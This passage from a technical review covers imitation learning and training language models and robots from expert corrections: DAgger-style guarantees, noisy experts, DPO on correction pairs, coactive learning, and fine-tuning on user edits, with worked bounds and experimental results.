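Sriraman and colleagues tested practical versions of these methods on two tasks. In the first, a very small transformer adds 31 numbers modulo 7, writing down the running total after each one. The noisy expert has a 20% chance of writing a random digit at each step, and once the total is wrong, every later digit is random. Only 0.29% of its demonstrations are free of errors. Behaviour cloning learned nothing from them. Standard on-policy distillation also failed, while both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy.

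During training, the student samples its tokens in standard distillation but always takes the most probable one in NAIL. This matters because the expert's labels also become random after a *student* error. The expert then can't help the student recover, and DAgger's guarantee requires that it can. Sampling produces more early errors, and so more useless labels. Even with no added noise, one version of standard distillation stayed near chance on this task, while behaviour cloning learned fastest of all. So the experiment supports interaction only when the student stays mostly on states where the expert is still useful.

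The other task was GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The student was a 270-million-parameter model from Google's Gemma 3 family, which started at 9% accuracy, and the expert was the one-billion-parameter version. The expert got 60% right when sampled at temperature 1. To make it noisy, the researchers raised the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to 4. Its answers then became random characters, and its accuracy fell to 0%. With the ordinary expert, all the interactive methods clearly beat behaviour cloning and the best reached roughly 40%, though a student this much smaller may be unable to represent the expert. With the noisy expert, behaviour cloning and standard distillation ended at 0%. NAIL still improved on the student's starting accuracy, but the paper is inconsistent about which versions did so. According to the main text, only the version in which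 the expert scores tokens that the student proposes improved. According to the appendix, the version in which the student learns to predict the expert's tokens did too.

Both noisy settings are extreme. When the researchers varied the length of the sums and the noise level, behaviour cloning sometimes learned better from slightly noisy data than from clean data. They suggest that the mistakes in the noisy data exposed the student to some states off the usual path, much as Pomerleau's shifted camera images did.

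### Paying for labels one at a time

The result that interaction cannot help in general is stated in terms of whole episodes, so an interactive episode with $H$ labels counts the same as a demonstration. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) measures the number of labels instead. Its algorithm, STAGGER, runs the current student, picks one random state from the episode, asks the expert for the right action there, updates the student and repeats.

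Suppose such a label costs $C$ times as much as one step of an ordinary demonstration. For the price of $N$ interactive labels, behaviour cloning gets $CN/H$ demonstrations. With a deterministic expert that the student can represent, the two bounds on regret are

$$\text{STAGGER: } \frac{uH\log|\Pi|}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{behaviour cloning: } \frac{RH\log|\Pi|}{CN}$$

so STAGGER has the better guarantee when $C$ is well below $R/u$. In a 1,000-step task with a reward of up to 1 per step and $u = 10$, an interactive label can cost anything well under 100 times as much as an offline one.

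The gain comes partly from variety. The steps within one demonstration depend on each other, so in the worst case a whole demonstration is no more informative than a single label. In the rare-prompt example, 1,000 labels cover 1,000 prompts if each label comes from a separate episode, but only one prompt if they all come from one long episode. The rest of the gain comes from recoverability, which is why STAGGER's bound has $u$ where behaviour cloning's has $R$.

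Li and Zhang compared the methods on four simulated robot-control tasks with 1,000 steps each. When each label counted the same for every method, STAGGER did better and was more stable, and on several tasks it matched or beat behaviour cloning with half as many labels. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks. The comparison leaves out the effort of running the student, which is negligible in simulation but not on a physical robot that needs a fresh run for every label.

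When a language model's answer gets a single pass-or-fail mark, $R = 1$, so the threshold is $1/u$. If one wrong token can turn a certain pass into a certain fail even when the expert writes everything after it, then $u = 1$, and interactive labels have no guaranteed advantage if they cost more than ordinary demonstrations. If the expert can nearly always recover from the error, so that a wrong token lowers the chance of passing by at most 0.1, interactive labels are worth buying at up to several times the price of demonstrations.

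### Continuous actions

Counting spoiled episodes works for a language model because it can match the expert exactly, token for token. A robot arm's actions, by contrast, are real numbers, such as joint angles, so a deterministic student that is off by a thousandth of a degree differs from the expert at every step. Then $\rho = 1$ and the bound is useless, even though the student may be performing well.

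*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions Are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this is more than a weakness of the analysis. Even when the effects of a disturbance die out by themselves and both expert and student are smooth and deterministic, a student that learns only from expert data can make larger errors acting alone than on that data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. Demonstrations along a narrow path contain little information about how the expert would react to being pushed off it. A student that guesses this reaction wrongly can amplify its own deviations. If each step makes a deviation 10% larger, one millimetre becomes about 12 centimetres after 50 steps.

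The result doesn't cover students that are suitably random or that use their history, which may help explain why robotics has moved towards policies that sample their actions or commit to several at once. It also doesn't apply if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the path. Labelling the student's own states is one way to get that spread, although the theorem doesn't itself prove that DAgger solves the problem.

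### What language models and robots have in common with these cases

Robots fit the conditions for interaction better. Their actions are usually continuous, and the student may be unable to represent the expert, as with Bagnell's drone. Many mistakes are easy to undo, such as closing a gripper slightly to the left of its target, though some, such as dropping a glass, are not. The obstacle is the effort of labelling. People find it awkward to name the right joint angles for one isolated moment, and Li and Zhang note that a short stretch of corrective driving may take less effort than labelling each of its states separately.

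Language models choose from a finite set of tokens and share their weights across steps, so the classical argument for interaction is weakest for them. The noisy-expert argument is more promising, because a model that samples its answers makes mistakes. But $\eta$ should count only the mistakes that derail the rest of the answer. One of those per 1,000 tokens, in solutions of 5,000 tokens, gives the factor of 149 in the table, while a model that corrects its own errors has a much lower effective rate. If a program can check the final answer, one can also discard the derailed demonstrations before training. With the same figures, that means generating about 150 solutions for each one kept, which takes a lot of compute but no interaction.

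The effort a label takes also depends heavily on who gives it. A stronger model can compute its next-token probabilities for a student's whole answer in one pass, which normally takes less compute than writing its own answer, so $C$ may even be below 1. A person has to read the student's answer up to the point in question before correcting anything, so $C$ could easily exceed the threshold for human labels.

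## Which conditions of the guarantee does a correction pair meet?

DAgger's guarantee requires labels on the states the student reaches, labels that an expert could give in those states, a loss that keeps disagreements rare, and repeated rounds. Whether a correction pair meets these conditions depends on what counts as one action, which could be the whole answer, a single token, or one turn of a longer task. Published work appears to cover only parts of this comparison, so any step without a cited source is an inference from the definitions.

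### The whole answer as one action

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, study correction pairs that arise naturally when people edit a writing or coding assistant's output. In their model, the student answers a prompt and the user edits the answer. Each prompt comes from the same fixed distribution, whatever the student wrote before. The original derivation of DPO fits this setup because it treats the whole response as a single choice (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024, *From r to Q*).

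With one decision per episode, errors cannot compound. The behaviour cloning bound is $\varepsilon$ and the DAgger bound is $u\varepsilon$, where $u$ is at most 1 and $\varepsilon$ is measured on the same prompts in both. The states are the prompts, so any set of answers to the right prompts covers them. A stronger model's fresh answer meets this condition as well as a correction does.

Long answers are still difficult, because $\varepsilon$ is now the chance that the student makes a mistake anywhere in the answer. If each token has a 1% chance of being a mistake, 99.3% of 500-token answers contain at least one. This $\varepsilon$ is the same quantity as the share of spoiled episodes in Foster and colleagues' argument.

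The assumption that prompts are fixed can also fail. In Misra and colleagues' writing-assistant example, the prompt includes the user's current document, and the assistant may have written earlier parts of it. In a chat, the user's next message responds to the last answer. Later prompts then depend on the student's earlier outputs, and the horizon is the number of turns.

### Each token as an action

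In the same 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues show that the DPO loss can also be derived with each token as an action and all the text so far as the state. Let $d(\text{token}\,|\,\text{text})$ be the log-ratio $\Delta$ from the DPO loss for a single token, given the text before it. The quantity inside the loss is $\beta$ times

$$\sum_{t} d(y_{w,t}\,|\,x, y_{w,<t}) \;-\; \sum_{t} d(y_{l,t}\,|\,x, y_{l,<t})$$

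where $y_{w,t}$ is token $t$ of the chosen answer, $y_{w,<t}$ is everything before it in that answer, and $y_l$ is the rejected answer.

In a ten-word version of the restaurant mistake, with one token per word, the student writes "In this table Paris has two of the five restaurants", and the reviser changes "two" to "three".

| Tokens | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Text before them | Effect on the loss |
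| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–5 | In this table Paris has | In this table Paris has | Identical | Cancels exactly |
| 6 | three | two | Identical, written by the student | Contrast on a state the student reached |
| 7–10 | of the five restaurants | of the five restaurants | Contains "three" in one answer and "two" in the other | Does not generally cancel |

*TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) derives this pattern from the gradient of the loss. Before the first difference, both answers have the same tokens after the same text, so their gradient terms cancel. After it, even identical tokens follow different text, so their terms need not cancel.

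The pair resembles a DAgger label only at token six. The student wrote the first five tokens, so it reached that state itself, and the pair contrasts its next token with the reviser's.

From token seven onwards, the chosen answer teaches the student to continue a text that the reviser has already corrected, as behaviour cloning would. The rejected answer passes through the states that follow the student's mistake, where DAgger would collect labels, but the pair contains no better action for those states. Training on the pair only lowers the probability of what the student wrote there relative to the chosen text. An expert asked to continue from "Paris has two" would have to recover, perhaps by writing "no, three". A correction removes the mistake instead, so the student gets no practice at recovering.

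The tokens after the edit can also contribute more to the gap than the edit does. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of "three" by 1 and lowered that of "two" by 1.5, so token six contributes 2.5 to the gap. If each later position contributes 0.2, the last four add 0.8. If the answer ran for 300 tokens after the edit, those tokens would add 60, and the edited word would account for 4% of the gap.

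Fodeh and colleagues call a related problem gradient dilution. They train models to extract structured records from text, using rejected records that each contain one small, realistic error. In their two datasets, only about 20% and 13% of the tokens in a correct output determine its score. The rest, such as punctuation and field names, also take up part of the update after the first difference.

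There is some evidence that DPO can cope with this. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with DPO on pairs of summaries, then gave it two summaries of a post about a job offer. One was correct, and the other changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job from entry level to management. The model's implied reward for each token, $\beta d$, changed at the altered words but little elsewhere, even after the first error. So whole-answer preferences can teach a model which words matter, but this is a qualitative result from a few examples, and the researchers chose the errors to be obvious.

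Another problem with real revisions is that the first difference may have nothing to do with the mistake. In the restaurant example from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, the answer and its revision share their first 15 words. Then the student's "we can use the following criteria" becomes "let's consider the following criteria". That change of wording is the only contrast on a shared state. The miscount comes in the next line, after the two texts already differ.

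A more careful reviser could avoid this. For mistakes a student makes only occasionally, *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) prompts the teacher to keep as much of the student's correct opening as possible and change as little as it can at the first error. If the teacher complies, the pair contrasts the mistake with its correction.

Opening tokens shared by both answers cancel in the loss, so removing them should make no difference. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) masks them anyway, to keep them out of the gradient. Masking would matter for a loss with a separate term for the chosen answer, but not for one that depends only on the gap between the two answers. The probabilities of the shared tokens can still change during training. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyses pairs that differ only in their last token,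 in a simplified model. An update aimed at that token also changes the weights that produce the earlier ones, and the longer the shared opening, the more easily the probabilities of both answers rise or fall together.

### Each turn as an action

In a *turn-level pair*, both items are single turns that follow the same history. The student wrote the rejected turn, and an expert or reviser wrote the chosen one. If the student also produced the history, the whole chosen turn is a label on a state the student reached, which is as close as a preference pair comes to DAgger. The term "turn-level pair" is not standard. *PLAYPEN* (Horst, Mazzaccara et al., 2025) classes DPO itself as a turn-level method because its feedback concerns whole turns rather than tokens.

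*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects pairs like this. A 7-billion-parameter student attempts a task in steps, each with some reasoning, some code and the result of running it. If the final answer is wrong, a 72-billion-parameter teacher reads the whole attempt and replaces the first wrong step. The student continues from there, and the teacher corrects any later mistakes the same way. Each correction yields a pair with a shared history, though the paper trains the student on the corrected attempts with supervised learning and then reinforcement learning, not DPO.

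Lyu and colleagues argue that correcting first errors makes the total error grow linearly with the horizon $H$ instead of quadratically. But their theorem assumes that the student disagrees with the teacher at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time in the states the student itself reaches. If the cost counts wrong actions and the teacher's action is the right one, adding the probabilities of error over the $H$ steps gives a bound of $H\varepsilon$, regardless of how the student was trained. The hard part is training a student that satisfies the assumption, which is the purpose of DAgger's repeated rounds.

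Correcting only the first error also leaves a gap in the data. The steps before that error are correct, and the student continues only after the teacher has replaced the wrong step. The resulting histories contain the student's own text, but they should almost never contain an uncorrected mistake. When the trained student does make a mistake, it is again in a state with few or no labels. In the version of DAgger that Li and colleagues use, by contrast, the teacher labels every turn of the run, including those that follow a bad one.

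Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026) show in *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* how much these histories differ. Their teacher is the same model as the student, but with written guidance on how to do the task. They found an unresolved error in 83–85% of a sample of histories that the student had produced without repairs, compared with 14–19% of the teacher's histories. They then trained students on all four combinations of who produced the history and who wrote the current turn, always using the teacher's next-token probabilities as labels.

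Gao and colleagues trained students on teacher turns that followed student-generated histories, a method they liken to DAgger. It gave the highest success rate in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. In a separate test, students trained this way also recovered best when restarted from histories containing mistakes. The results support using the student's states, but neither experiment tested a preference loss.

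It also suggests that a turn is a better unit than a token. The worst combination used student histories and student turns, with the teacher labelling each token in the turn. When the teacher continued from the student's reasoning and half of its tool call, the share of appropriate continuations fell from 80% to 56% for the smaller of the two models tested. The teacher can't delete a half-written command, so a mistake in the middle of a turn may be harder to recover from than one in an earlier turn, which would make $u$ in the bound larger.

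A pair whose two actions share a history does not meet DAgger's condition on states if that history comes from the expert. In *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026), the student proposes four possible actions at a point in an expert's run. The method discards any that match the expert's action and uses the most likely of the rest as the rejected action. None of the proposed actions is carried out, so the student never reaches a state of its own. These pairs meet DAgger's condition no better than behaviour cloning does, yet training on them raised a 9-billion-parameter model's success rate on simulated retail customer service from 22% to 41%. Some of the benefit of turn-level pairs must therefore come from something other than the student's states. Chen and Yuille also sometimes insert a past mistake and its correction into the history, and this may contribute by adding some states from outside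 the expert's runs.

Chen and Yuille also prove a link between DPO and cross-entropy, the supervised loss that DAgger uses. If the rejected action is sampled from the student and the chosen action comes from the expert in the same state, the average DPO gradient at the start of training is $\beta/2$ times the cross-entropy gradient. Both gradients are taken with respect to the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. A turn-level pair therefore initially acts like a DAgger label.

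DAgger's proof requires that a low loss ensure few disagreements with the expert. DPO's loss doesn't meet this condition, because it can be low even when both actions in a correction pair have a low probability and the student usually takes a third action. Chen and Yuille keep a supervised term on the expert's action partly to stop its probability from falling.

### The reviser knows how the attempt ended

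Unlike a DAgger expert, a reviser usually sees the whole attempt when correcting it, as in Misra and colleagues' model of user edits. This hindsight can affect a correction in two ways.

A teacher that has read the student's output to the end can find the step where things went wrong and focus its labels there. This requires fewer labels, but the guarantee depends on the average error over all the states the student visits, and a low error on the selected states doesn't establish a low error on the rest.

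More seriously, hindsight can change the label itself. An agent might try to open a settings file at turn 3, get an error, and discover at turn 5 that the file is in another folder. A reviser who has read turn 5 can rewrite turn 3 with the right folder. The corrected turn works, but an expert acting at turn 3 could not have known the folder and would have searched for the file first. A student trained on many such corrections learns to guess at information it has not yet seen.

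Suppose two folders are equally likely to be correct and nothing in the state indicates which one is. The reviser always names the correct folder, so even the best student disagrees with the reviser half the time at that step. As with Bagnell's drone, this error becomes part of $\varepsilon_N$, and more rounds cannot remove it.

The problem is smaller when the student writes a single answer without using tools. It receives no new information as it writes, so whatever the reviser learns from the attempt was in principle available from the prompt. The student may still be unable to work it out before choosing its next word. Zhang and colleagues' sentence-level method reduces the risk by giving the stronger model only the text before the sentence it rewrites, although the method still uses a check on the final solution to choose which rewrites to keep.

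Hindsight does little harm if it can be turned into a rule that the student could have followed at the time. *SteerDistill* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains agents whose weights have been rounded to a few bits so that they need fewer resources to run. The teacher is the original, unrounded model. It compares a failed attempt with a successful run of the same task, finds the first turn where their effects differ, and writes guidance that includes a general rule and when to apply it. In one example, the agent tried to read a file before entering the file's directory, although its reading tool only worked in the current directory. An agent can follow a rule to enter the directory first without knowing what happens later.

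The student then retries the turn with the guidance, from the same history. In a diagnostic test on tool-use tasks, at least one of four attempts was correct at 82.3% of these turns with guidance, compared with 9.6% without it. Finally, the student trains to act the same way without the guidance. The trained students had their weights rounded to four bits, and their average scores on five benchmarks were within one point of the original models'. Hindsight clearly helped here, but the student began as a compressed copy of its teacher, which probably made the corrections unusually easy to learn.

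### One batch of corrections is one round

In DAgger's terms, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' one batch of corrections is a single round, so $N=1$ and the regret formula reduces to

$$\varepsilon_1 + \gamma_1 = \ell_1(\pi_1)$$

The right-hand side of the bound is the loss of the original student on its own states. If the original student disagreed with the expert 20% of the time and the retrained one fits the new labels with 1% error, the bound still uses the 20%. The retrained student's loss enters the bound only after that student has acted and the expert has labelled the states it reached.

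Those states can differ greatly from the old ones. If training changes the student's choice at one token in 100, then by the hundredth token about 63% of answers will have departed from what the old student would have written. Further passes over the same pairs improve the fit to the old batch but add no new states.

This doesn't matter for coverage when the whole answer is one action, because the prompts stay the same. But the rejected answers still go out of date, so training may penalise mistakes the student no longer makes.

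Several methods for agents do repeat the loop. Cui and colleagues collect new attempts in every cycle, and Gao and colleagues refresh the student's data over eight rounds. Chen and Yuille refresh only the rejected actions, so the states still come from the expert. Cui's and Gao's methods both replace the student's old data instead of adding to it, so DAgger's argument for stability doesn't apply to them.

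The table compares the three levels for a pair trained with DPO.

| | Whole answer | Token | Turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can errors compound? | No, if prompts are fixed | Yes | Yes |
| Is the label on a state the student reaches? | Yes, as with any answer to the same prompt | Only at the first edited token | Yes, if the student produced the history |
| Could an expert give the label without hindsight? | In principle, since the prompt is all there is to know | Not always, if the reviser has read the rest | Yes, if the expert has not seen later turns |
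| Does a low loss ensure few disagreements? | No | No | No |
| Are repeated rounds needed? | Not to cover the prompts | Yes, but a single batch is one round | Yes, and some methods for agents repeat them |

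## What has been proved about learning from corrections?

DAgger's proof assumes that every label is the right action, but a reviser may only make an answer somewhat better. Researchers working on search engines, robots and writing assistants have proved guarantees for learning from such improvements. These guarantees require assumptions about how much each correction helps, but the reviser doesn't always have to know the best answer. They measure error one answer at a time, which is a problem when answers affect later states.

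### Better, but not the best

*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) studies a system that, in each round, receives a context, such as a search query, and presents an object, such as a ranked list of pages. The user responds with a better object. If a search engine lists pages A, B, C, D and the user clicks on B and D, the implied correction is the order B, D, A, C, which is probably still not the best possible ranking. In another of the paper's examples, a person fixes some mistakes in a machine translation, which produces what this report calls a correction pair.

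Let $U(x,y)$ be the utility of object $y$ to the user in context $x$. The system never observes this number. In round $t$, it presents $y_t$, the user returns $\bar y_t$, and the best possible object is $y_t^*$. The feedback is *α-informative* if

$$U(x_t,\bar y_t) - U(x_t,y_t) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big[U(x_t,y^*_t) - U(x_t,y_t)\big] - \xi_t$$

The parameter $\alpha$ ($0 < \alpha \le 1$) is the share of the possible improvement that a correction achieves. The slack $\xi_t \ge 0$ allows for corrections that fall short of that share or lower the utility. If the system's answer has a utility of 40, the best answer has a utility of 90 and $\alpha = 0.2$, the correction should reach 50. A correction that reaches only 45 has a slack of 5.

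The learning algorithm, the *preference perceptron*, scores each object with a weighted sum of its features, $w\cdot\phi(x,y)$, and presents the object with the highest score. After the correction, it updates the weights:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \phi(x_t,\bar y_t) - \phi(x_t,y_t)$$

Features that are stronger in the correction than in the original gain weight, and features that are weaker lose it. Suppose the user's utility is also a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights $w_*$, and no feature vector is longer than $R$. Then after $N$ rounds,

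$$\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^N \big[U(x_t,y_t^*) - U(x_t,y_t)\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{t=1}^N \xi_t \;+\; \frac{2R\,\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt N}$$

The left-hand side is the average regret, the utility that the user loses per round compared with the best objects. (The paper writes $T$ for the number of rounds, but $T$ is the horizon here.)

In the proof, each update to the weights $w$ has a length of at most $2R$ and no positive component along the current weights, because the presented object already had the highest score. The length of $w$ after $N$ rounds is therefore at most $2R\sqrt N$. Each update also raises $w\cdot w_*$ by exactly the utility that the correction added. Since $w\cdot w_*$ cannot exceed the product of the lengths of $w$ and $w_*$, all the corrections together can add at most $2R\sqrt N\,\lVert w_*\rVert$ in utility. Large corrections must therefore become rare,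 and if corrections achieve a share $\alpha$ of the possible improvement, large mistakes must become rare too.

With $R\lVert w_*\rVert = 1$, no slack and $\alpha = 0.5$, the bound is 0.04 after 10,000 rounds. With $\alpha = 0.1$, reaching the same bound takes 250,000 rounds, because the number of rounds needed grows as $1/\alpha^2$. Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no algorithm can beat the $1/\sqrt N$ rate in general, even when every correction is perfect. Slack is more damaging than a small $\alpha$, because more rounds do not remove its effect. An average slack of 0.01 with $\alpha = 0.1$ adds 0.1 to the bound, however many rounds there are.

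In practice, weak corrections can increase regret less than this suggests. On a web-search dataset, regret with a simulated user at $\alpha = 0.1$ was much less than ten times that at $\alpha = 1$, since many corrections were better than the minimum required. To check whether real feedback improves results at all, Shivaswamy and Joachims used data from 16 students who had each answered ten questions with Google. Rankings inferred from the students' clicks were better than the originals for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. The corrections remained accurate for students who had received the top ten results in reverse order, which makes good pages harder to find but also makes the ranking easier to improve.

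### Turning any feedback into a loss

People often find it hard to demonstrate the right action to a robot, but they can push its arm, choose between two options or tell it to stay away from the stairs. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) treats all of these as evidence about a loss $L_t(a)$ that the teacher has in mind but cannot write down. Its algorithm turns each piece of feedback into a *pseudo-loss* $\tilde L_t(a)$ that it can compute for every action. If the teacher names an action, for example, the pseudo-loss can be 0 for that action and 100 for the others.

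Let $a_t$ be the robot's action, $\hat a_t$ the action with the lowest pseudo-loss and $a_t^*$ the action the teacher would most like. The proof assumes

$$\tilde L_t(a_t) - \tilde L_t(\hat a_t) \;\ge\; L_t(a_t) - L_t(\hat a_t) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big[L_t(a_t) - L_t(a_t^*)\big]$$

The left inequality requires the pseudo-loss to penalise the robot's action, relative to $\hat a_t$, at least as heavily as the teacher's loss does. A designer can arrange this by making the pseudo-loss steep enough, though larger losses also increase the constant in the final bound. The right inequality is the α-informative condition without slack, so every correction has to improve on the robot's action.

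Together, the two inequalities imply that low pseudo-loss gives low regret on the teacher's hidden loss. Any no-regret online learner then has total hidden regret of at most order $\sqrt N/\alpha$ over $N$ rounds, or $1/(\alpha\sqrt N)$ per round on average, as in coactive learning. Pseudo-losses are awkward to minimise directly, so the learner minimises a convex upper bound on them. The regret bound requires some policy in the class to have a total convex loss of at most order $\sqrt N$ on all the feedback, which is close to assuming realizability.

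That requirement limits how general the method is. Schmittle and colleagues present coactive learning as a special case, but the convex loss they use for it can add up to order $N$ even for the best policy. The general argument then gives a bound proportional to $N$, which is uninformative. To recover the $\sqrt N$ rate, they have to use the perceptron's own proof.

In simulated tests of the method, a small robotic car followed set paths through three homes, choosing among 64 short trajectories at each step. Programmed teachers trained it to avoid doors, stairs or chairs, using named actions, comparisons or rough instructions such as "avoid doors". Named actions consistently required the fewest corrections, and neither comparisons nor rough instructions were better than the other in all three homes. The car still did its task well with moderate random noise in the teacher's judgement, but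 with twice as much noise it followed the path without avoiding the doors.

A separate test varied how large the hidden loss had to be before the teacher stepped in. Tolerant teachers gave fewer corrections, and the cars they trained did not account for the stairs or chairs. The theory assumes that the teacher gives informative feedback whenever the robot falls short, but a teacher who accepts anything "good enough" gives none for small faults. Similarly, a reviser who returns a mediocre answer unchanged would produce no correction pair to learn from.

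### When people edit a model's answers

The theory that comes closest to correction pairs as language-model developers use them is the one by Misra and colleagues. They describe the reviser by the probability $q(y'\,|\,x,y)$ that a user turns answer $y$ to prompt $x$ into $y'$. The target is an ideal policy $\pi^*$, which trades off a low expected editing cost against staying close to the reference model. Their main assumption, the *balance equation*, links the two:

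$$\frac{q(y'\,|\,x,y)}{q(y\,|\,x,y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y'\,|\,x)}{\pi^*(y\,|\,x)}$$

Suppose the ideal policy would write a certain short email 60% of the time and a certain long one 20% of the time. The balance equation then requires that users shown the long email change it to the short one three times as often as users shown the short email change it to the long one.

This makes edits fit the Bradley–Terry model behind DPO. A pair containing these two emails can arise in two ways: either the student wrote the long one and the user shortened it, or the student wrote the short one and the user lengthened it. If the student writes the long email 30% of the time and the short one 10% of the time, the first case is three times as common because of the student and three times as common again because of the user. The short email is therefore the chosen item in nine pairs out of ten. In general,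 with $c(x,y)$ as the expected cost of editing answer $y$,

$$P(y' \text{ is the chosen item}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c(x,y)-c(x,y')}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the reward equal to the negative of the editing cost divided by $\beta$. DPO can therefore be justified even though nobody compared the two answers and only one of them came from the student.

The assumption suits revisions of taste better than corrections of fact. If the correct count is 3, a competent reviser changes "2 of the 5 restaurants" to "3 of the 5" and never does the reverse. The balance equation then requires the ideal policy to give the wrong count zero probability. But the ideal policy reweights the reference model, and when the editing cost is bounded, it gives some probability to everything the reference model might write. A reviser who only improves answers therefore breaks the assumption.

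### How far one round of edits can go

Misra and colleagues also assume that, whatever the student wrote, the user has a probability of at least $\gamma$ of producing the single best answer. Together with the balance equation, this implies that editing brings any policy $\pi$ closer to the ideal one:

$$\text{distance}(q\circ\pi,\;\pi^*) \;\le\; (1-\gamma)\;\text{distance}(\pi,\;\pi^*)$$

Here $q\circ\pi$ is the distribution of answers after $\pi$ writes them and the user edits them. The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of answers. Editing shrinks this distance because, with probability $\gamma$, the edited answer does not depend on the original answer, so the distance after editing is at most $1-\gamma$ times the distance before.

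Supervised fine-tuning on the edits teaches the student to imitate $q\circ\pi$, the distribution of its old answers after editing. Even with unlimited data, the result may be far from ideal. Theorem 1 in the paper therefore has an error term proportional to $1-\gamma$ that more data cannot reduce. To reduce this error, the new student has to write new answers for the user to edit. In an appendix, Misra and colleagues prove that the total regret of this repeated procedure grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers.

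The table shows the bound for a student that starts at a distance of 0.5. The last column adds an error of 0.01 in each round because the student does not fit the edits perfectly.

| Chance of the best answer, $\gamma$ | After one round | After ten rounds | After ten rounds, with fitting errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.00000005 | 0.0125 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

One round of corrections from a strong reviser achieves most of the possible improvement, and the remaining error soon comes almost entirely from imperfect training. If the reviser is weak, a single round hardly helps, and errors from imperfect training accumulate more because later rounds remove less of them.

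Unlike DAgger, this loop trains the student only on the latest edits. A DAgger label stays correct however old it is, because it is the expert's action in that state. But partially edited answers from an early student will usually be worse than those from a later student, so keeping the old edits could hold the student back.

The numbers are upper bounds, and the real limit depends on the user. In one of the paper's examples, the user's edited answers do not depend on the original, so a single round reaches the ideal policy even if $\gamma$ is small. At the other extreme, a user might leave 20% of answers untouched at random and replace the rest with answers from the ideal policy. This user satisfies the balance equation, and the fine-tuned student stops at exactly a fifth of the starting distance from the ideal policy because it also learns to copy the untouched answers.

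For long texts, $\gamma$ is also likely to be tiny. Editing leaves the ideal policy's distribution unchanged, so the ideal policy must give the best answer a probability of at least $\gamma$. Few people would want an assistant that writes the same email word for word 80% or even 10% of the time. The values in the table make more sense if "the best answer" means a group of nearly equivalent answers, but the theorem does not cover that case.

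### What DPO gains and what it pays

DPO on the same edits avoids the error floor, because it uses the direction of an edit and does not treat the edited answer as the goal. An edit that fixes only the greeting of an email still shows which greeting the user prefers. Theorem 2 guarantees that DPO comes within any chosen error $\varepsilon$ of the ideal policy, provided the number of edits $n$ is large enough. Leaving out constants, the full version in the appendix requires

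$$n \;\gtrsim\; \frac{C^2\,\log|\Pi|}{s^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The student's errors in comparing answers may be larger on the answers it writes after training than on those in the data, and the coverage number $C$ limits how much larger. If $C$ is 10, DPO may need 100 times as many edits as with $C=1$. The other new quantity, $s$, is the slope of the function $\sigma$ at the largest difference in reward that the analysis allows. When that difference is 10, $1/s^2$ is about 500 million, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the number of edits scales than for calculating it.

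Misra and colleagues argue that DPO should cope better with weak revisers because this result does not depend on $\gamma$. But their proof treats the second answer in each edit pair as a fresh draw from the ideal policy, which is true only if users ignore what the student wrote and start again. For users who make partial edits, $C$ would have to compare the trained student's answers with the pairs those edits produce, and it could then be much larger. The result would still have no error floor, but it would no longer show that DPO learns as well from weak edits as from strong ones.

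### Strong and weak users

The experiment simulated users with a 32-billion-parameter language model, Qwen 3. Each user had hidden preferences, such as "second person narrative" or "brief", that depended on the type of article. A *strong user* edited the student's answer to satisfy all of them, while a *weak user* picked only some of them to satisfy each time. The student, the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1, wrote 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails for each type of user to edit.

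After training, the students wrote 200 new answers per task, all for the strong user. The table gives the average ratio of word-level changes to the length of the student's answer. A lower ratio is better.

| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.511 | 0.492 |
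| Fine-tuning on edits | 0.538 | 0.930 | 0.416 | 0.454 |
| DPO | 1.079 | 0.827 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| DPO and fine-tuning losses combined | 0.209 | 0.359 | 0.344 | 0.486 |
| Choosing among the three trained students during the test | 0.277 | 0.440 | 0.420 | 0.374 |

The results for fine-tuning largely matched the theory. Fine-tuning reduced the cost of summaries by 43% with the strong user's edits and by less than 2% with the weak user's. On emails, DPO did better than fine-tuning and worked equally well with either user's edits.

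The summarization results fit the theory less well. DPO on the strong user's edits increased the measured amount of editing from 0.946 without training to 1.079. DPO did better with the weak user's edits, which the theory doesn't explain. For the strong user's summaries, DPO also led to more editing than no training when a different model, Llama 3.3, played the user in the test.

Part of the problem may be that students trained with DPO tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off the repetition before measuring how much editing the outputs needed. They also chose the training settings that made held-out edits most likely, which is closer to the aim of fine-tuning than to that of DPO. Combining the two losses gave by far the best summaries, but for the weak user's emails the combination was barely better than no training. The method in the last row, which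 tries the trained students in turn and increasingly uses those whose answers need less editing, was never the best but had the smallest worst-case gap.

The experiment had three runs per setting and no human users. It also did not measure $\gamma$ or check the balance equation, so it tested the theory's broad predictions but not its assumptions.

### When an answer changes the next state

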